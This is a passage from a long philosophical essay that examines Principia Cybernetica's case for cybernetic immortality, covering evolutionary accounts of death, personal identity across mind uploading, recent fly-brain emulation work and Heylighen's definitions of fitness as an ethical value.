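Heylighen came to reject the Manifesto's claim that nature destroys old bodies to make room. In Principia Cybernetica's *The Evolutionary Causes of Aging and Death* (1997), he quotes the claim and objects that it treats nature as an intelligent agent that looks ahead. He explains death as a side effect of limited resources, since whatever an organism uses to repair itself it cannot use to reproduce. Heylighen estimates that people in a natural environment lived for 20 to 30 years on average. Genes that equipped a body to last 1,000 years would have brought very little advantage,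 because hunger, disease or a predator would probably have killed it long before. Genes that favoured early reproduction spread instead. Researchers tested this idea by letting fruit flies reproduce only at an advanced age, and doubled the flies' lifespan within a few years.

This explanation is called the disposable soma theory. The biologist George Williams proposed a different one, in which genes that help an organism when it is young harm it later in life, but ageing has no purpose in either account.

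Heylighen's correction helps the case for immortality in one way, because if death never benefited evolution, people need not worry that abolishing it will hinder evolution. But Turchin and Joslyn relied on a contrast between an age in which death was necessary and a new age in which it is not, and concluded that evolution now calls for immortality. If death was only ever a side effect, evolution has no goal that either death or immortality would serve, though people may still have excellent reasons of their own to abolish death. Turchin believed he could easily restate the argument in stricter language, without describing nature as a planner, but he did not do so in the dialogue.

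The argument has another weakness, which is easiest to see in a later version. In *Memetic Evolution*, Joslyn and Turchin (1993) compare memes to genes and write that "memes must be immortal". Brains carry memes as bodies carry genes, and Joslyn and Turchin considered bodies expendable. Culture would then need ideas to last, but not the people who have them. Joslyn and Turchin can correctly reply that brains also invent memes, whereas bodies do not invent genes. But every generation brings new brains that can also invent memes, so the death of an old one is a waste only if its replacement would have contributed less.

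### Old ideas and dead scientists

A person's replacement might contribute more than the person would by living on. Turchin's questioner says that births and deaths let new brains adjust to new situations, and that without them the world would fill with old people who cannot get beyond the notions of their youth. Turchin answers that births will continue, because he assumes the universe has room for everyone. He adds that immortal minds will not become rigid, because they will no longer depend on biological material.

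Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin (2019), in *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?*, tested the physicist Max Planck's claim that death makes way for new ideas. They identified 452 eminent life scientists who died between 1975 and 2003 while still active in research. They compared 3,076 small fields in which these scientists had worked with 31,142 similar fields whose eminent scientists were still alive. Relative to the comparison fields, the dead scientists' former collaborators published 20.7 per cent fewer papers in the field after the death, while scientists who had never worked with them published 8.6 per cent more. These additional papers drew on different literature and were disproportionately likely to become highly cited.

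So a death can open a field to new ideas, at least in the life sciences, but the rigidity of old minds does not seem to be the problem. Most of the effect came from the fields of stars who died relatively young, and for older stars it was small and uncertain. Outsiders seem to have stayed away because they were unwilling to challenge a leading figure. Azoulay and colleagues found little sign that stars had used their influence over grants and journals to keep them out.

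This complicates both Turchin's position and his questioner's. A star with a perfectly flexible mind might deter newcomers just as effectively, and an immortal one would never leave. Instead of relying on death to make room for newcomers, universities could make eminent people change fields from time to time.

It is also unclear whether these deaths benefited science overall. The outsiders moved into the star's field from other work rather than publishing more in total, and the authors call the implications for social welfare "ambiguous". But the study covered a world in which every star eventually dies. If none did, a modest effect in each field might add up over centuries.

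### Keeping the knowledge without the person

Heylighen and Turchin put more weight on knowledge in their page on ethics on Principia Cybernetica Web. Evolution would be much more efficient, they write, if people could keep everything they learned from experience and discard it only in favour of something better. But this is a reason to preserve what people know, which can be done without preserving the people themselves. A surgeon can film her operations, train her successors and spend her last working years answering questions on a computer. If she does this well, her hospital will keep most of what she knew, even though she does not survive.

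A defender of the argument can say that much of what a surgeon knows cannot be written down or taught. The drop in publications by star scientists' collaborators after the star dies fits this, since the collaborators apparently lost something that the published papers had not preserved, though it may have been money or influence rather than knowledge. But the better a learning computer captures such skills, the less culture needs the surgeon herself. The computer could keep her judgement about difficult operations and leave out her childhood memories. Turchin and Joslyn measure the waste of a death by what evolution loses, which may be very little even when the person's family desperately wants them back.

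### A replacement for religion

Turchin and Joslyn also had a social reason for this goal. In the Manifesto they write that great civilisations have always had great religions to tell people what to live for. Modern production easily satisfies people's basic needs while belief in an afterlife is fading, and they fear that this combination will degrade society. Cybernetic immortality could take the place of the afterlife and provide "the ultimate goals and values for the emerging global civilization". They admit that their ideas about it are "very abstract and vague", but think that a distant goal can still shape what people value now. Turchin recalls in the dialogue that when he read science fiction about space flight as a boy, he would never have believed that people would reach the Moon before he turned forty.

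Religions attached moral conditions to their promise of an afterlife, but a machine that stores minds would work as well for a torturer as for a nurse. People who want such a machine have reason to support science and to keep society going until someone builds it, though that is much less guidance than a religion offers.

Another difficulty is that most people who read the Manifesto in 1989 could expect to die before immortality was achieved. Turchin and Joslyn argue there that mortals will never settle distant stars, because nobody makes a decision without being rewarded for it. By that rule, these readers had no reason to make sacrifices for an immortality they would not share. The rule is surely too strong, since people save money for grandchildren they will never see grow up. But if people will work for a future they won't live to see, they may not need the promise of immortality to give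 their lives a purpose.

Heylighen later looked for a replacement for religion that does not promise immortality. In *The Third Story of the Universe*, Heylighen, Beigi and Vidal (2024) agree that religion gives people meaning and that the traditional scientific worldview does not. They propose fitness, consciousness and synergy (cooperation from which everyone gains) as values, and hope people will find meaning as parts of a planetary whole. They cite a study in which people who found life comprehensible, manageable and meaningful were better protected from anxiety and depression, while religiosity on its own made no difference. If that holds generally, a society losing its religion needs a coherent worldview more than a new promise of immortality.

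### An immortal person who keeps changing

On Principia Cybernetica Web, the editors define immortality as infinite survival and "lack of change or variety". In the Manifesto, Turchin and Joslyn promise almost the opposite, that immortal people will not be frozen as they are. They again compare people to genes, which have lasted by being copied but have mutated so much that human chromosomes are nothing like those of primitive viruses. Immortal people might likewise become as different from people today as people today are from viruses. Only the "defining principle of the human person" would probably stay the same.

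Turchin and Joslyn do not say what that principle is. The best candidate is the creative act of free will, which they call the "biological function" of a human being. But all creative people share this, so its survival would not mean that any particular one had survived.

Pickering, writing about transhumanists in general, criticises cybernetic immortality for "freezing and narrowing" what a human being can be. The complaint about freezing does not apply to Turchin, who wanted people to keep developing. The complaint about narrowing has more force, because the editors hope to preserve self-consciousness, personal histories and creative abilities, but do not mention the body or anything a person does without thinking.

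The prospect of so much change may also disappoint the people it is meant to attract. Stambler argues in *Life-extensionism as a pursuit of constancy* that people who seek longer life have generally wanted to stabilise the body or personality they already have. Someone who wants that would take little comfort in a very different being one day descending from them.

In the dialogue, Turchin answers that constancy is always relative. A thing remains the same, he says, as long as it changes only a little at a time, because "an object is its history". He finds death unjustifiable because it destroys the soul suddenly. By this standard, a person would still count as having survived even if they changed, in small steps, into something that had none of their memories, cared about none of the same things and would not recognise their name.

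## Would the person survive the transfer?

On Principia Cybernetica Web, the project's editors hope that people could keep forever "the form or organization with which we identify our 'I'". They assume that whoever has a person's organisation is that person, even if the person's brain dies in one room and a computer starts up in another.

A person's knowledge, behaviour or experience might outlast the body. For a harbour pilot who has brought ships into the same port for thirty years, knowledge includes where the sandbanks lie. Her behaviour is what she would say and do, and her experience is what it is like for her to stand on the bridge in fog. A chart can preserve some of her knowledge, and a good mimic some of her behaviour, without preserving any of her experience. Even a machine with experiences just like hers might be someone new who had inherited her memories.

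According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Personal Identity*, most philosophers who have written on the subject since the early twentieth century think that people persist through some kind of psychological continuity. The simplest version, which relies on memory, fails. Suppose a student pays a library fine. As a middle-aged lawyer she remembers paying it, but as an old woman she remembers her legal career and has forgotten the fine. By the memory test, the old woman is the lawyer and the lawyer is the student, but the old woman is not the student, which is impossible.

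Philosophers therefore use a broader relation. A later person is psychologically connected to an earlier one if the later person's mental states exist largely because of the earlier person's, in the right way. The two are psychologically continuous if a chain of such connections links them. Philosophers disagree about what "the right way" is. If someone copied everything in one brain into another, Sydney Shoemaker would count the result as the same person, as the editors' view of cybernetic immortality requires, but Peter Unger would not.

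### Replacing a brain piece by piece

Heylighen stated without argument that the same organisation could exist in neurons or transistors. In *Absent Qualia, Fading Qualia, Dancing Qualia*, Chalmers (1995) defends the related claim that two systems have the same experiences if their functional organisation is the same in enough detail. He describes a system's functional organisation by listing its parts, the states each part can be in, and how each state depends on earlier states and on inputs.

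Chalmers argues that a silicon copy of his brain would probably have conscious experience. He starts by assuming that it would feel nothing, then imagines surgeons replacing his neurons one at a time with chips that do exactly the same work. On that assumption, his experience must disappear at some point during the replacement. If it disappears all at once, replacing a single neuron ends a rich inner life, which would be unlike any known law of nature. If it fades, there must be someone halfway, whom Chalmers calls Joe. Joe watches a basketball game and exclaims at the bright red uniforms, but he sees only a tepid pink. He reasons perfectly well, yet he is wrong about nearly everything he feels and can never find out. Chalmers finds this so implausible that he concludes experience probably does not fade at all.

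Chalmers offers this as an argument from plausibility, not a proof. Mogensen notes in *How to Resist the Fading Qualia Argument* that even if Chalmers's principle is true, the laws of nature may allow only neurons, glia and similar materials to have the required organisation. The argument also leaves open whether the same person survives. If surgeons replaced the pilot's neurons with chips, the finished brain would see fog as she did, but it might not be her.

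Many people feel that a person would survive the slow replacement of her neurons but not a procedure in which technicians freeze her brain, slice it, scan it and build a copy. In *The Fallacy of Favoring Gradual Replacement Mind Uploading Over Scan-and-Copy*, Wiley and Koene (2015) trace part of this preference to the idea, which they find in later work by Chalmers and others, that slow replacement might preserve a stream of consciousness. They argue that either both procedures preserve the person or neither does. They assume that both produce the same artificial brain, atom for atom, and compare each with a third procedure that replaces every neuron at the same instant.

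Instant replacement seems to differ from scanning and copying only in distance. Even in instant replacement, an artificial neuron can't occupy the same place as the one it replaces, so each neuron's function has to jump some 10 to 100 microns. Over a whole brain, these jumps add up to hundreds or thousands of kilometres. Wiley and Koene ask why a few metres across an operating theatre should then be fatal. Instant replacement differs from slow replacement only in speed, and even slow replacement is fast. To finish in 100 days, surgeons would have to replace 10,000 neurons every second without a break, and to finish in one day, a million. Wiley and Koene see no reason why a slightly higher speed should kill a person who would survive a lower one.

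Wiley and Koene's argument depends on gradual replacement and scanning and copying having the same result, but origin can matter even when results are identical. A perfect forgery of a banknote is still a forgery because of where it came from. Turchin's view that an object is its history commits him to something similar. Wiley and Koene reply that no examination of the finished brain could reveal whether the person had survived, so the simpler theory omits the difference. But a brain's history is an ordinary fact that a witness could record. The dispute is over whether that fact matters to survival, and simplicity alone does not settle it. Wiley and Koene also do not show that anyone survives. A person who is sure that scanning and copying is death could accept their whole argument and conclude that gradual replacement is death too.

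### Two copies at once

Technicians who can build one copy of the pilot can build two. Suppose they destroy her brain and start copies A and B. If she is both A and B, then A and B must be the same person. But A may be guiding a tanker while B sits in a laboratory, so they are not the same person. She therefore cannot be both, and since the copies are exactly alike at the start, nothing makes her one rather than the other.

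Turchin's comparison with genes hides this difficulty. A gene can exist in millions of bodies at once because "the same gene" means the same kind of gene. Olson (2003), in *An Argument for Animalism*, points out that if people were something like computer programs, each of us would also be a kind of thing and could exist in several copies, as a web browser does. The pilot would then survive as long as any copy ran. But a copy facing deletion would take little comfort from that, because it would lose everything it had experienced since the copies diverged.

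Duplication is a practical problem for the project, since a stored mind needs spare copies to survive accidents. Copies that nobody runs do no harm, but if several run at once, many psychological-continuity theorists would say that the person has ceased to exist. Two separate people cannot both be identical to the original, so these theorists add a rule that a later person is you only if nobody else is continuous with you at the same time. If copying a brain's state counts as continuity, the rule has the odd result that running a copy of you would kill you, even if nobody touched you.

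Parfit (1971), in *Personal Identity*, argues that identity isn't what matters in survival and that people should stop caring about it. He uses a case from the philosopher David Wiggins, in which surgeons divide a man's brain and put each half into a new body. Both of the resulting people have his character and seem to remember his life. Parfit notes that people have survived with half their brains destroyed, so the man would survive if surgeons transplanted one half and destroyed the other. He asks how two successful transplants could then count as a failure. He concludes that the man's relation to each of the two people contains everything that matters in ordinary survival, although the man can't be identical to both.

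In this case, half a living brain still connects the man with each successor. A computer copy would have no such link, but Parfit's later view covers it. Steuwer (2020) writes in *Why It Does Not Matter What Matters* that, for Parfit, what matters is psychological connectedness and continuity "with any cause". This view suits the project better than any other position here, because it makes running copies harmless and nobody has to decide which of them is the pilot.

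Parfit's view of identity also weakens the project's appeal. He thinks that believing in a deep fact about identity makes people more depressed by the thought of ageing and death. A reader who gave up that belief would have less reason to fear being scanned and destroyed, but might also find an ordinary death easier to accept, and Turchin's ethics depends on people finding death intolerable.

### Change without limit

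Parfit adds that identity is all-or-nothing, whereas most of the relations that matter come in degrees. This is awkward for editors who want people both to last forever and to keep evolving. Suppose the pilot, now electronic, keeps 90 per cent of her memories and traits from each decade to the next and replaces the rest. After a century she has about 35 per cent of the originals, and after a thousand years about 0.003 per cent. She is still psychologically continuous with the woman who brought in ships, because each decade overlaps heavily with the next. But although nobody has died, hardly any direct connection remains, and by Parfit's standard most of what mattered is gone.

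Wiley and Koene suggest that a person can survive while gradually losing her identity, which gives the editors a possible answer. An eighty-year-old may have nothing left of the mind she had as a child, yet no one says that the child died. This is a fair description of how people talk about ageing, but a pilot who dreads losing herself may not care whether the process counts as survival.

The inventor Ray Kurzweil, whom Stambler discusses, wants people to be able to grow while staying the same person. He compares a mind to an old file on a new computer. People can add any number of new files without deleting the old one, and he expects a person's core to change only gradually. Most people who want to live for a very long time probably have this in mind, and it is more cautious than what Turchin and Joslyn foresaw in the Manifesto. Keeping a core also limits how far someone can change. A memory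 that the pilot never consults and no longer cares about connects her with her past about as well as an old diary would.

### The thinking animal

Philosophers who hold the biological view, or animalism, reject the idea of transfer. Olson argues for animalism from three premises: a human animal is sitting in your chair, that animal is thinking, and you are the only thinking being in your chair. It follows that you are the animal. Anyone who denies the conclusion has to say that no animal is there, that human animals can't think, or that two thinkers are sharing the chair.

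Olson also holds that no animal could have inorganic parts. If a surgeon replaces a limb with a metal one, the animal gets smaller and has something attached to it. In Chalmers's story, then, the pilot would shrink a little with every chip and at some point die. Olson allows that there could be inorganic people, so there might be a person at the end, but it would not be the pilot.

Most people have an intuition that conflicts with this view. If surgeons moved your cerebrum, the upper part of the brain, into another head, the person who woke up would think she was you, and many people think she would be right. Olson has to say that you would stay behind with an empty head. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that animalists generally admit that this objection has force but think other considerations outweigh it.

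The project describes human beings as organised matter, but this does not settle whether a person would survive the transfer, because a living body is also organised, by the processes that feed it, repair it and hold it together. Turchin and Joslyn identified the person with the highest level of this organisation and gave no argument that a person could survive without the lower levels.

### The computer that carries on

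In the editors' example, a computer that has learned to anticipate its user carries on after she dies. If the computer is enough like her to be her after her death, it was also enough like her the day before, when there would have been two of her. The editors avoid this conclusion by saying that she and the computer have merged. Her death would then be like losing half a brain, which people can survive.

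But the remaining half of a brain was already doing part of the thinking. The pilot's computer can predict that she will pull her hand away from a hot kettle without itself feeling pain. The comparison works better if she has handed some of her thinking over to the computer, such as working out the tides, because that part would continue. If she handed over more and more of it for decades, the case would begin to resemble gradual replacement. Chalmers's argument would still not cover it, because he requires each new part to do exactly what the old part did, and a computer may reach the same answer in a different way.

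*State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons et al., 2025) describes this as the difference between simulation and emulation. A simulation matches a system's outputs, while an emulation matches them by reproducing the system's internal causes at some chosen level of detail. The report's example of a simulation is a language model trained on someone's diary. It can imitate the writer's style and opinions, but if asked about a childhood memory missing from the diary, it would probably invent a plausible answer. An emulation would find the memory or report that it was not there. The pilot's computer has far more data than a diary contains, but that data also covers only her outward behaviour.

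How much the person's survival matters depends on which of the project's arguments is at issue. The argument from evolution requires only that knowledge and creativity continue. A computer that kept finding safer routes into the harbour would meet that requirement even if it felt nothing. The appeal to the fear of death requires that the pilot herself continue or, if Parfit is right, at least that someone with experiences who is psychologically continuous with her does. That can happen only if animalism is false or irrelevant, a machine can have experiences, and psychological continuity is enough whatever causes it. The editors' example gives little reason to think even that the computer can have experiences.

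### Fly brains in 2026

Emulation is the more promising technique for someone who wants to survive, and researchers have so far tried it on very small animals. Google Research's *A connectomics milestone* announced a complete map of the male fruit fly's brain and central nervous system in September 2026, the largest brain map to date. The map covers over 166,000 neurons, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google maps entire brain and central nervous system*. Bates, Phelps and colleagues (2026) also mapped a fly's brain and nerve cord. They write in *Distributed control circuits across a brain-and-cord connectome* that only worms and sea squirts had complete maps before. Those animals have 1,000 to 10,000 synapses, or connections between neurons, while a fly has about 100 million.

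A human brain has roughly 86 billion neurons, about half a million times as many as the fly. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that mapping cost $16,500 per neuron for the first worm and about $100 in recent work on young zebrafish. At $100 per neuron, mapping one human brain would cost $8.6 trillion, before allowing for the greater size and complexity of mammalian neurons.

Michael Andregg of the San Francisco company Eon Systems reported in *We've Uploaded a Fruit Fly* (2026) that a simulated fly brain was controlling a simulated body with 91 per cent behaviour accuracy. He used the brain's wiring, the number of synapses in each connection, which neurons excite others and which inhibit them, and a simple model of how a neuron fires. Two days later, in *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026), the company called the result a work in progress and a first step.

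Mineault (2026) states in *Are flies playing Beat Saber?* that nobody has uploaded a fly. A wiring map gives the number of connections between neurons, but not the exact strength and delay of each synapse or the electrical properties of each cell. The model Andregg used gives every neuron the same properties and sets the strength of all connections with a single constant that its makers found by trial and error. According to Nexithon Technologies' *The Fly in the Machine* (2026), the simulated fly cannot form a memory.

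Convincing movement is also weak evidence that the fly's own organisation has survived, because training can make up for the wrong wiring. Two weeks after Andregg's announcement, The Transmitter's *‘Digital sphinx’ raises questions about connectome models* reported that other researchers had made a digital fly's body move with a neural network based on a worm's wiring.

A fly is also a favourable case. Mineault explains that fly brains are much alike and that their wiring largely determines what they do, whereas learning shapes much of what the mammalian cortex does. A map of one fly's brain is therefore a fairly good map of fly brains in general. The pilot wants to keep whatever makes her different from other people, and she learned most of that.

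### Simulated people and Pickering's objection

Simulating a particular person's behaviour is already much easier. In *Generative Agent Simulations of 1,000 People* (2024), Joon Sung Park and colleagues interviewed 1,052 people for about two hours each and gave the transcripts to a language model to predict their survey answers. Because people do not always repeat their own answers, the participants took the surveys twice, two weeks apart. On the General Social Survey, a long-running American questionnaire, the model predicted participants' answers 85 per cent as accurately as the participants reproduced them two weeks later.

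These simulations capture much of what people would tell a pollster. But they contain only the memories that came up in the interview, and matching someone's survey answers is no evidence of conscious experience. If a two-hour interview is enough to predict a person's answers this well, accurate prediction can't show that the simulation contains the rest of the person.

An interview also favours what people can explain about themselves, which bears on Andrew Pickering's objection to cybernetic immortality. In his essay for Metanexus, he argues that the conscious, reasoning mind is a picture of the self that the Enlightenment invented, not a timeless human essence. He says he would hate to see technology make this picture "irrevocably true" by uploading that mind and discarding the body and the unconscious.

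Pickering draws on British cybernetics, which treated the brain mainly as an organ for acting and adapting. In 1945 the neurophysiologist Grey Walter and his colleagues found that people who faced a flickering strobe light with their eyes closed saw moving, coloured patterns. No one could have discovered this by reflection. Pickering concludes that different material surroundings bring out different selves, and he expects an uploaded person to be very unlike the original.

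This challenges the premise that organisation does not depend on its material. Chalmers does not answer it, because in his thought experiment the chips stay connected to a body and receive the same signals as before, which would not be true of a mind in a data centre. The editors could reply that people who become blind or paralysed also receive different signals and are still themselves. They could also reply that they welcome new kinds of self anyway.

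Pickering's objection applies most clearly to skills that people can't put into words. The pilot may feel through the deck that a ship is about to touch mud, without knowing how she can tell. She probably wouldn't mention this skill in a two-hour interview, and she would have no use for it in a machine without a deck under it.

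## Fitness and survival as the basic values

Fitness is a more general value in the project's ethics than cybernetic immortality. Heylighen and his co-editors try to derive from it long life, happiness, freedom and much else that people ordinarily consider good. In Principia Cybernetica's *What is the meaning of life?*, Heylighen's short answer is "to increase fitness", though he adds that in some circumstances it is enough not to decrease it. Whether anyone has a reason to accept this value is a separate question from what it requires, which depends on what fitness is.

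### What Heylighen means by fitness

In Principia Cybernetica's *Fitness*, Heylighen defines the fitness of a system as the average number of instances expected at the next time step, divided by the present number. If a wood contains 200 beetles of one type this year and 240 are expected next year, that type has a fitness of 1.2. Types with a fitness above one spread, and those with a fitness below one eventually disappear.

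A system can be fit because it lasts, as a crystal does, or because it makes copies of itself, as a bacterium does. It can also be fit because new instances keep arising independently. Snowflakes soon melt and have no offspring, but more form whenever the conditions are right. This concept of fitness is much broader than the biological one.

He also distinguishes absolute from relative fitness, using two senses of the English word "fit". A system is absolutely fit if it is robust in itself, and relatively fit if it suits its surroundings. The distinction depends on where one draws the system's boundary. Oxygen in the air is an external condition for an animal but an internal one for the ecosystem of plants and animals, because plants make oxygen from carbon dioxide and animals turn it back into carbon dioxide.

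Elsewhere on Principia Cybernetica Web, "absolute" fitness has another meaning. A system that can survive situations A, B and C is absolutely fitter than one that can survive only A and B. Gould had pointed out that a woolly mammoth is fitter than a hairless elephant only while the climate stays cold. The site's reply is that the mammoth is still absolutely fitter than a cold-blooded reptile, which could not have adapted to the cold even with hair. But this method can rank two systems only if one can survive everything the other can, so it can't rank a system that survives A, B and C against one that survives C, D and E. The mammoth and the reptile may be such a pair, since many reptiles can go without food for far longer than a warm-blooded animal can.

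### A formula and a counterexample

Heylighen gives a mathematical version in Principia Cybernetica's *Definition of Fitness in terms of transition probabilities*, which he labelled as unfinished. He considers a system that moves at random among n states. The fitness of a state xᵢ is the sum of the probabilities of moving into it from every state, including itself:

F(xᵢ) = Σⱼ P(xⱼ → xᵢ).

From any state, the system must either move to another state or stay where it is, so the probabilities of these outcomes add up to 1. The fitness values of all the states therefore add up to n, the number of states, and if one state has a fitness above 1, another must have a fitness below 1. Heylighen reasons that more transitions enter a high-fitness state than leave it, and concludes that as the process runs, "high fitness states will become more probable".

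A system with five states shows that this does not always happen. Suppose that states 3, 4 and 5 always move to X, that X always moves to Y, and that Y stays at Y. Three states lead to X, so F(X) = 3. X and Y itself lead to Y, so F(Y) = 2. The other three states have a fitness of 0, and the total is 5, as it should be. If the system is equally likely to start in any state, the probabilities develop like this:

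| | X | Y | States 3, 4 and 5 together |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| After one step | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0 |
| After two steps | 0 | 1 | 0 |

X has the highest fitness, but after two steps the system has left it permanently. Three states lead into X, so it is briefly the most likely state, but X then leads to another state, where the system stays.

The formula goes wrong because it gives every state the same weight. That is correct at the start, when X's share grows from 0.2 to 0.6, a ratio of 3. But by the second step, states 3, 4 and 5 are empty and contribute nothing. Heylighen is right that unequal fitness values allow a process to become more orderly. In this example the entropy, a measure of how evenly the probability is spread, falls from 2.32 bits to 0.97 and then to 0. But the system need not end up in the state with the highest F.

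One could repair the formula by counting over two steps instead of one, which gives X a fitness of 0 and Y a fitness of 5. But then someone has to decide how many steps to count, and biologists face the same problem. Pence and Ramsey, in *A New Foundation for the Propensity Interpretation of Fitness*, describe a mutation in fruit flies that does not change how many offspring a fly has but makes all of them sterile. The mutant is as fit as its neighbours if we count offspring, but has a fitness of 0, like X, if we count grandchildren. In other species, some mutations cause sterility only dozens of generations later.

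The biologist J. M. Thoday had proposed measuring fitness by the probability that descendants will survive for some fixed long period, such as 100 million years. Pence and Ramsey object that any such date is arbitrary. Their own measure is a long-run growth rate:

F = exp( lim (1/t) · E[ln φ(t)] ), as t goes to infinity.

Here φ(t) is the number of an organism's descendants at time t, and E is the average over all the futures its line might have, weighted by their probabilities. Pence and Ramsey do not use the expected number of descendants in the infinite future, because if every line eventually dies out, every organism would have a fitness of zero. To avoid a similar problem with their own formula, they assume there is always some chance of survival. They admit this assumption is biologically unrealistic, but describe ways around it.

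The choice of period matters even more in ethics, because it changes the advice. If a fishing village doubles its catch, it may grow for one generation and starve in the next. Principia Cybernetica's *Evolutionary Values* recommends maximising the probability that our genes or memes "will still be around in future generations", but does not specify how many generations. The recommendation favours the larger catch if only the next generation counts, but if all of future time counts and everything eventually dies out, no choice is better than any other. It therefore needs a period in between, which the concept of fitness does not determine.

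### The charge of tautology

Critics have long called "survival of the fittest" an empty phrase. If the fittest organisms are by definition those that survive, it means only that the survivors survive. Philosophy Now quotes the philosopher of science Karl Popper, who saw little difference, if any, between the two statements. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Fitness*, biologists have often encouraged the objection by defining fitness as success in reproducing.

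Heylighen, who accepted the charge, defends his principle in *The Principle of Selective Retention* (Heylighen, 1991) by comparing it to a rule of logic. He argues that the truth that stable configurations last has the same role in the study of evolution as the rule that A and not-A cannot both be true has in logic. People need that rule to reason, even though they learn nothing about the world from it.

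Many philosophers of biology answer the charge differently, by treating fitness as a propensity, or a tendency to produce offspring with certain probabilities. Fitness then makes reproduction likely without guaranteeing it. A very fit deer may die in a rockfall before it has any young, and a fragile glass may never break. Fitness can therefore help explain why some animals leave more offspring than others, just as, in Pence and Ramsey's comparison, a sturdy glass tends to break less often than a fragile one. Heylighen conceded more to the critics than he needed to, because his first definition already treats fitness this way, referring to the instances one can expect rather than those that actually appear.

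The propensity view also has difficulties, because a measure of an organism's prospects has to include more than its average number of offspring. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives an example from the philosopher Robert Brandon, in which organisms of one type have two offspring every year, while those of another have one in odd years and three in even years. Both average two a year, but if each generation takes a year and the parents die, an organism of the first type has 2¹⁰ = 1,024 descendants after ten years, and one of the second has 3⁵ = 243. Uneven reproduction leads to fewer descendants in the long run, and other features of the environment can matter just as much.

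Neither defence makes the principle useful as advice. Someone who wants to be fitter needs to know what helps in a particular environment, and a principle true of every configuration in every environment does not contain that information. The editors must therefore add facts about the world to derive any concrete value from fitness, and each derivation is only as reliable as those facts.

### From survival to constant innovation

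*Evolutionary Values* argues that survival requires continual progress, because anyone who stops trying new variations will eventually lose to competitors who continue. The argument relies on the Red Queen principle, which the biologist Leigh Van Valen proposed in 1973 and named after the character in Lewis Carroll's *Through the Looking-Glass* who must run as fast as she can to stay in the same place. If rabbits become faster, foxes must become faster too, or go hungry. The editors conclude from this that the ultimate good is the continuation of evolution, which they take to include a constant increase in fitness, and therefore in intelligence, organisation and "general mastery over the universe".

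Van Valen's own findings do not support such a steady increase. If improvements added up, old species ought to be safer than young ones, but according to the article *Red Queen hypothesis*, he found that within a group of similar organisms, both are equally likely to die out. His explanation was that whenever one species improves, it makes life harder for the others, which then improve in turn, so no species gains fitness in the long run. Heylighen accepts something similar about people in *The generalized "Peter Principle"* (Heylighen, 1993), where he writes that human beings still struggle for survival as energetically as bacteria do.

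An evolutionary race can leave all the competitors worse off. In Principia Cybernetica's *The Red Queen Principle*, Heylighen gives the example of trees in a forest. A tree that grows slightly taller than its neighbours takes some of their light, so they have to grow taller too. In the end each tree receives as much light as before but puts far more resources into its trunk. Unlike trees, people can sometimes agree to end a race, as when states sign a treaty to limit their weapons, and this may be a better way to survive than winning it.

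Some lineages have also lasted a long time without much visible progress. Horseshoe crabs that looked much like today's were alive more than 400 million years ago. They have probably kept changing in less visible ways, such as in their defences against disease, and a defender of the principle could point to this. But such changes keep an animal alive without making it more intelligent or more highly organised, and those are the qualities the editors wanted to derive.

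Their argument works best where people face rivals that adapt. Bacteria evolve resistance to antibiotics, so doctors need new drugs just to keep treating the same infections. Other inventions create new dangers, and then the period considered matters again. Suppose a society has a 1 in 10,000 chance of dying out each year. A new technology would halve this risk, but there is a 1 per cent chance that introducing it will destroy the society at once. The technology improves the society's chances only over periods longer than about 200 years, so it is worth adopting if the goal is to survive the next millennium, but not if the goal is only to survive the next century.

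### Happiness as a sign of fitness

The editors connect fitness with happiness through the origin of feelings. Animals that enjoyed food, safety and sex left more descendants than animals that did not, so most of what people find pleasant promotes fitness. In Principia Cybernetica's *Happiness*, Heylighen describes feelings as substitutes for natural selection. Thirst makes an animal drink before dehydration can kill it. A happy person, he concludes, is close to the state in which a body survives best and can correct any departure from it. To do so, people need resources, the knowledge to use them, and confidence in their ability to solve problems.

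Happiness seems to correlate with individual survival. Heylighen reports that people in good health are more satisfied with their lives, and that happy people are much less likely to fall ill and die. Some of this correlation is presumably due to illness making people unhappy, but happiness is still a reasonable rough sign of physical health.

Higher life satisfaction does not always come with more reproduction, the other part of biological fitness. Finns regularly come at or near the top of international rankings of life satisfaction, but Finnish women have fewer than 1.5 children on average. Women in Niger have about six, and people there report much lower satisfaction. A population needs roughly 2.1 children per woman to replace itself. If women in a country have 1.4, and nobody moves in or out, each generation is about two-thirds the size of the one before. By Heylighen's definition,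 the population's fitness is 0.67, and after five generations it shrinks to about 13 per cent of its original size.

The sociologist Ruut Veenhoven, whose data Heylighen uses, does not expect happiness to go with large families. In *Happiness as a Signal of Good Fit with Human Nature*, Veenhoven (2007) treats feeling well as one sign that surroundings suit an organism's nature. He counts the continuation of the species as another sign, but says that it need not involve high birth rates. His claim is plausible, but "fit" here means suitability rather than reproductive success, so people can feel very well in surroundings where they hardly reproduce.

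Heylighen could answer that memes matter more than genes in a cultural species, and that the ideas of happy, prosperous countries spread widely even if their populations shrink. But this would undermine his reason for treating happiness as a sign of fitness, which is that natural selection acted on the genes that produce feelings. It did not select feelings for their effect on the spread of ideas, so his argument gives no reason to expect a happy person's ideas to spread further than a miserable person's.

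Feelings can also be out of date. A taste for sugar helped people when sugar was scarce, but it damages their health now that sugar is sold everywhere. The editors partly recognise this problem. They write that genes may make people greedy, jealous or aggressive because selection has favoured genes rather than humanity as a whole, and they want a shared code of ethics to restrain these feelings. On Principia Cybernetica Web, Heylighen and Turchin also warn that evolved mechanisms contain wisdom "about past situations". If so, people need another way to find out which pleasures still promote fitness, and once they had it, they would no longer need happiness as a sign of fitness.

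### The opioid example

The editors call the utilitarian aim of "the greatest happiness for the greatest number" largely synonymous with maximising the fitness of humanity. In their view, the two differ mainly in time scale. Suppose a government could make everyone perfectly happy now by handing out opioids, but people could not sustain this in the long term. According to the editors, evolutionary values would then require people to reject the drugs, because long-term survival matters more than short-term pleasure.

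A utilitarian would reject them too. Most utilitarians count future happiness as well as present happiness, and a society that collapses next year will have little happiness after that. The example therefore does not separate the two theories unless it is changed. Suppose machines could feed the drugged population, raise its children and fend off every danger indefinitely. The editors' stated objection, that the situation cannot last, would no longer apply. They could object that the people have stopped developing, but they value development because survival requires it, and here the machines can do the necessary innovating.

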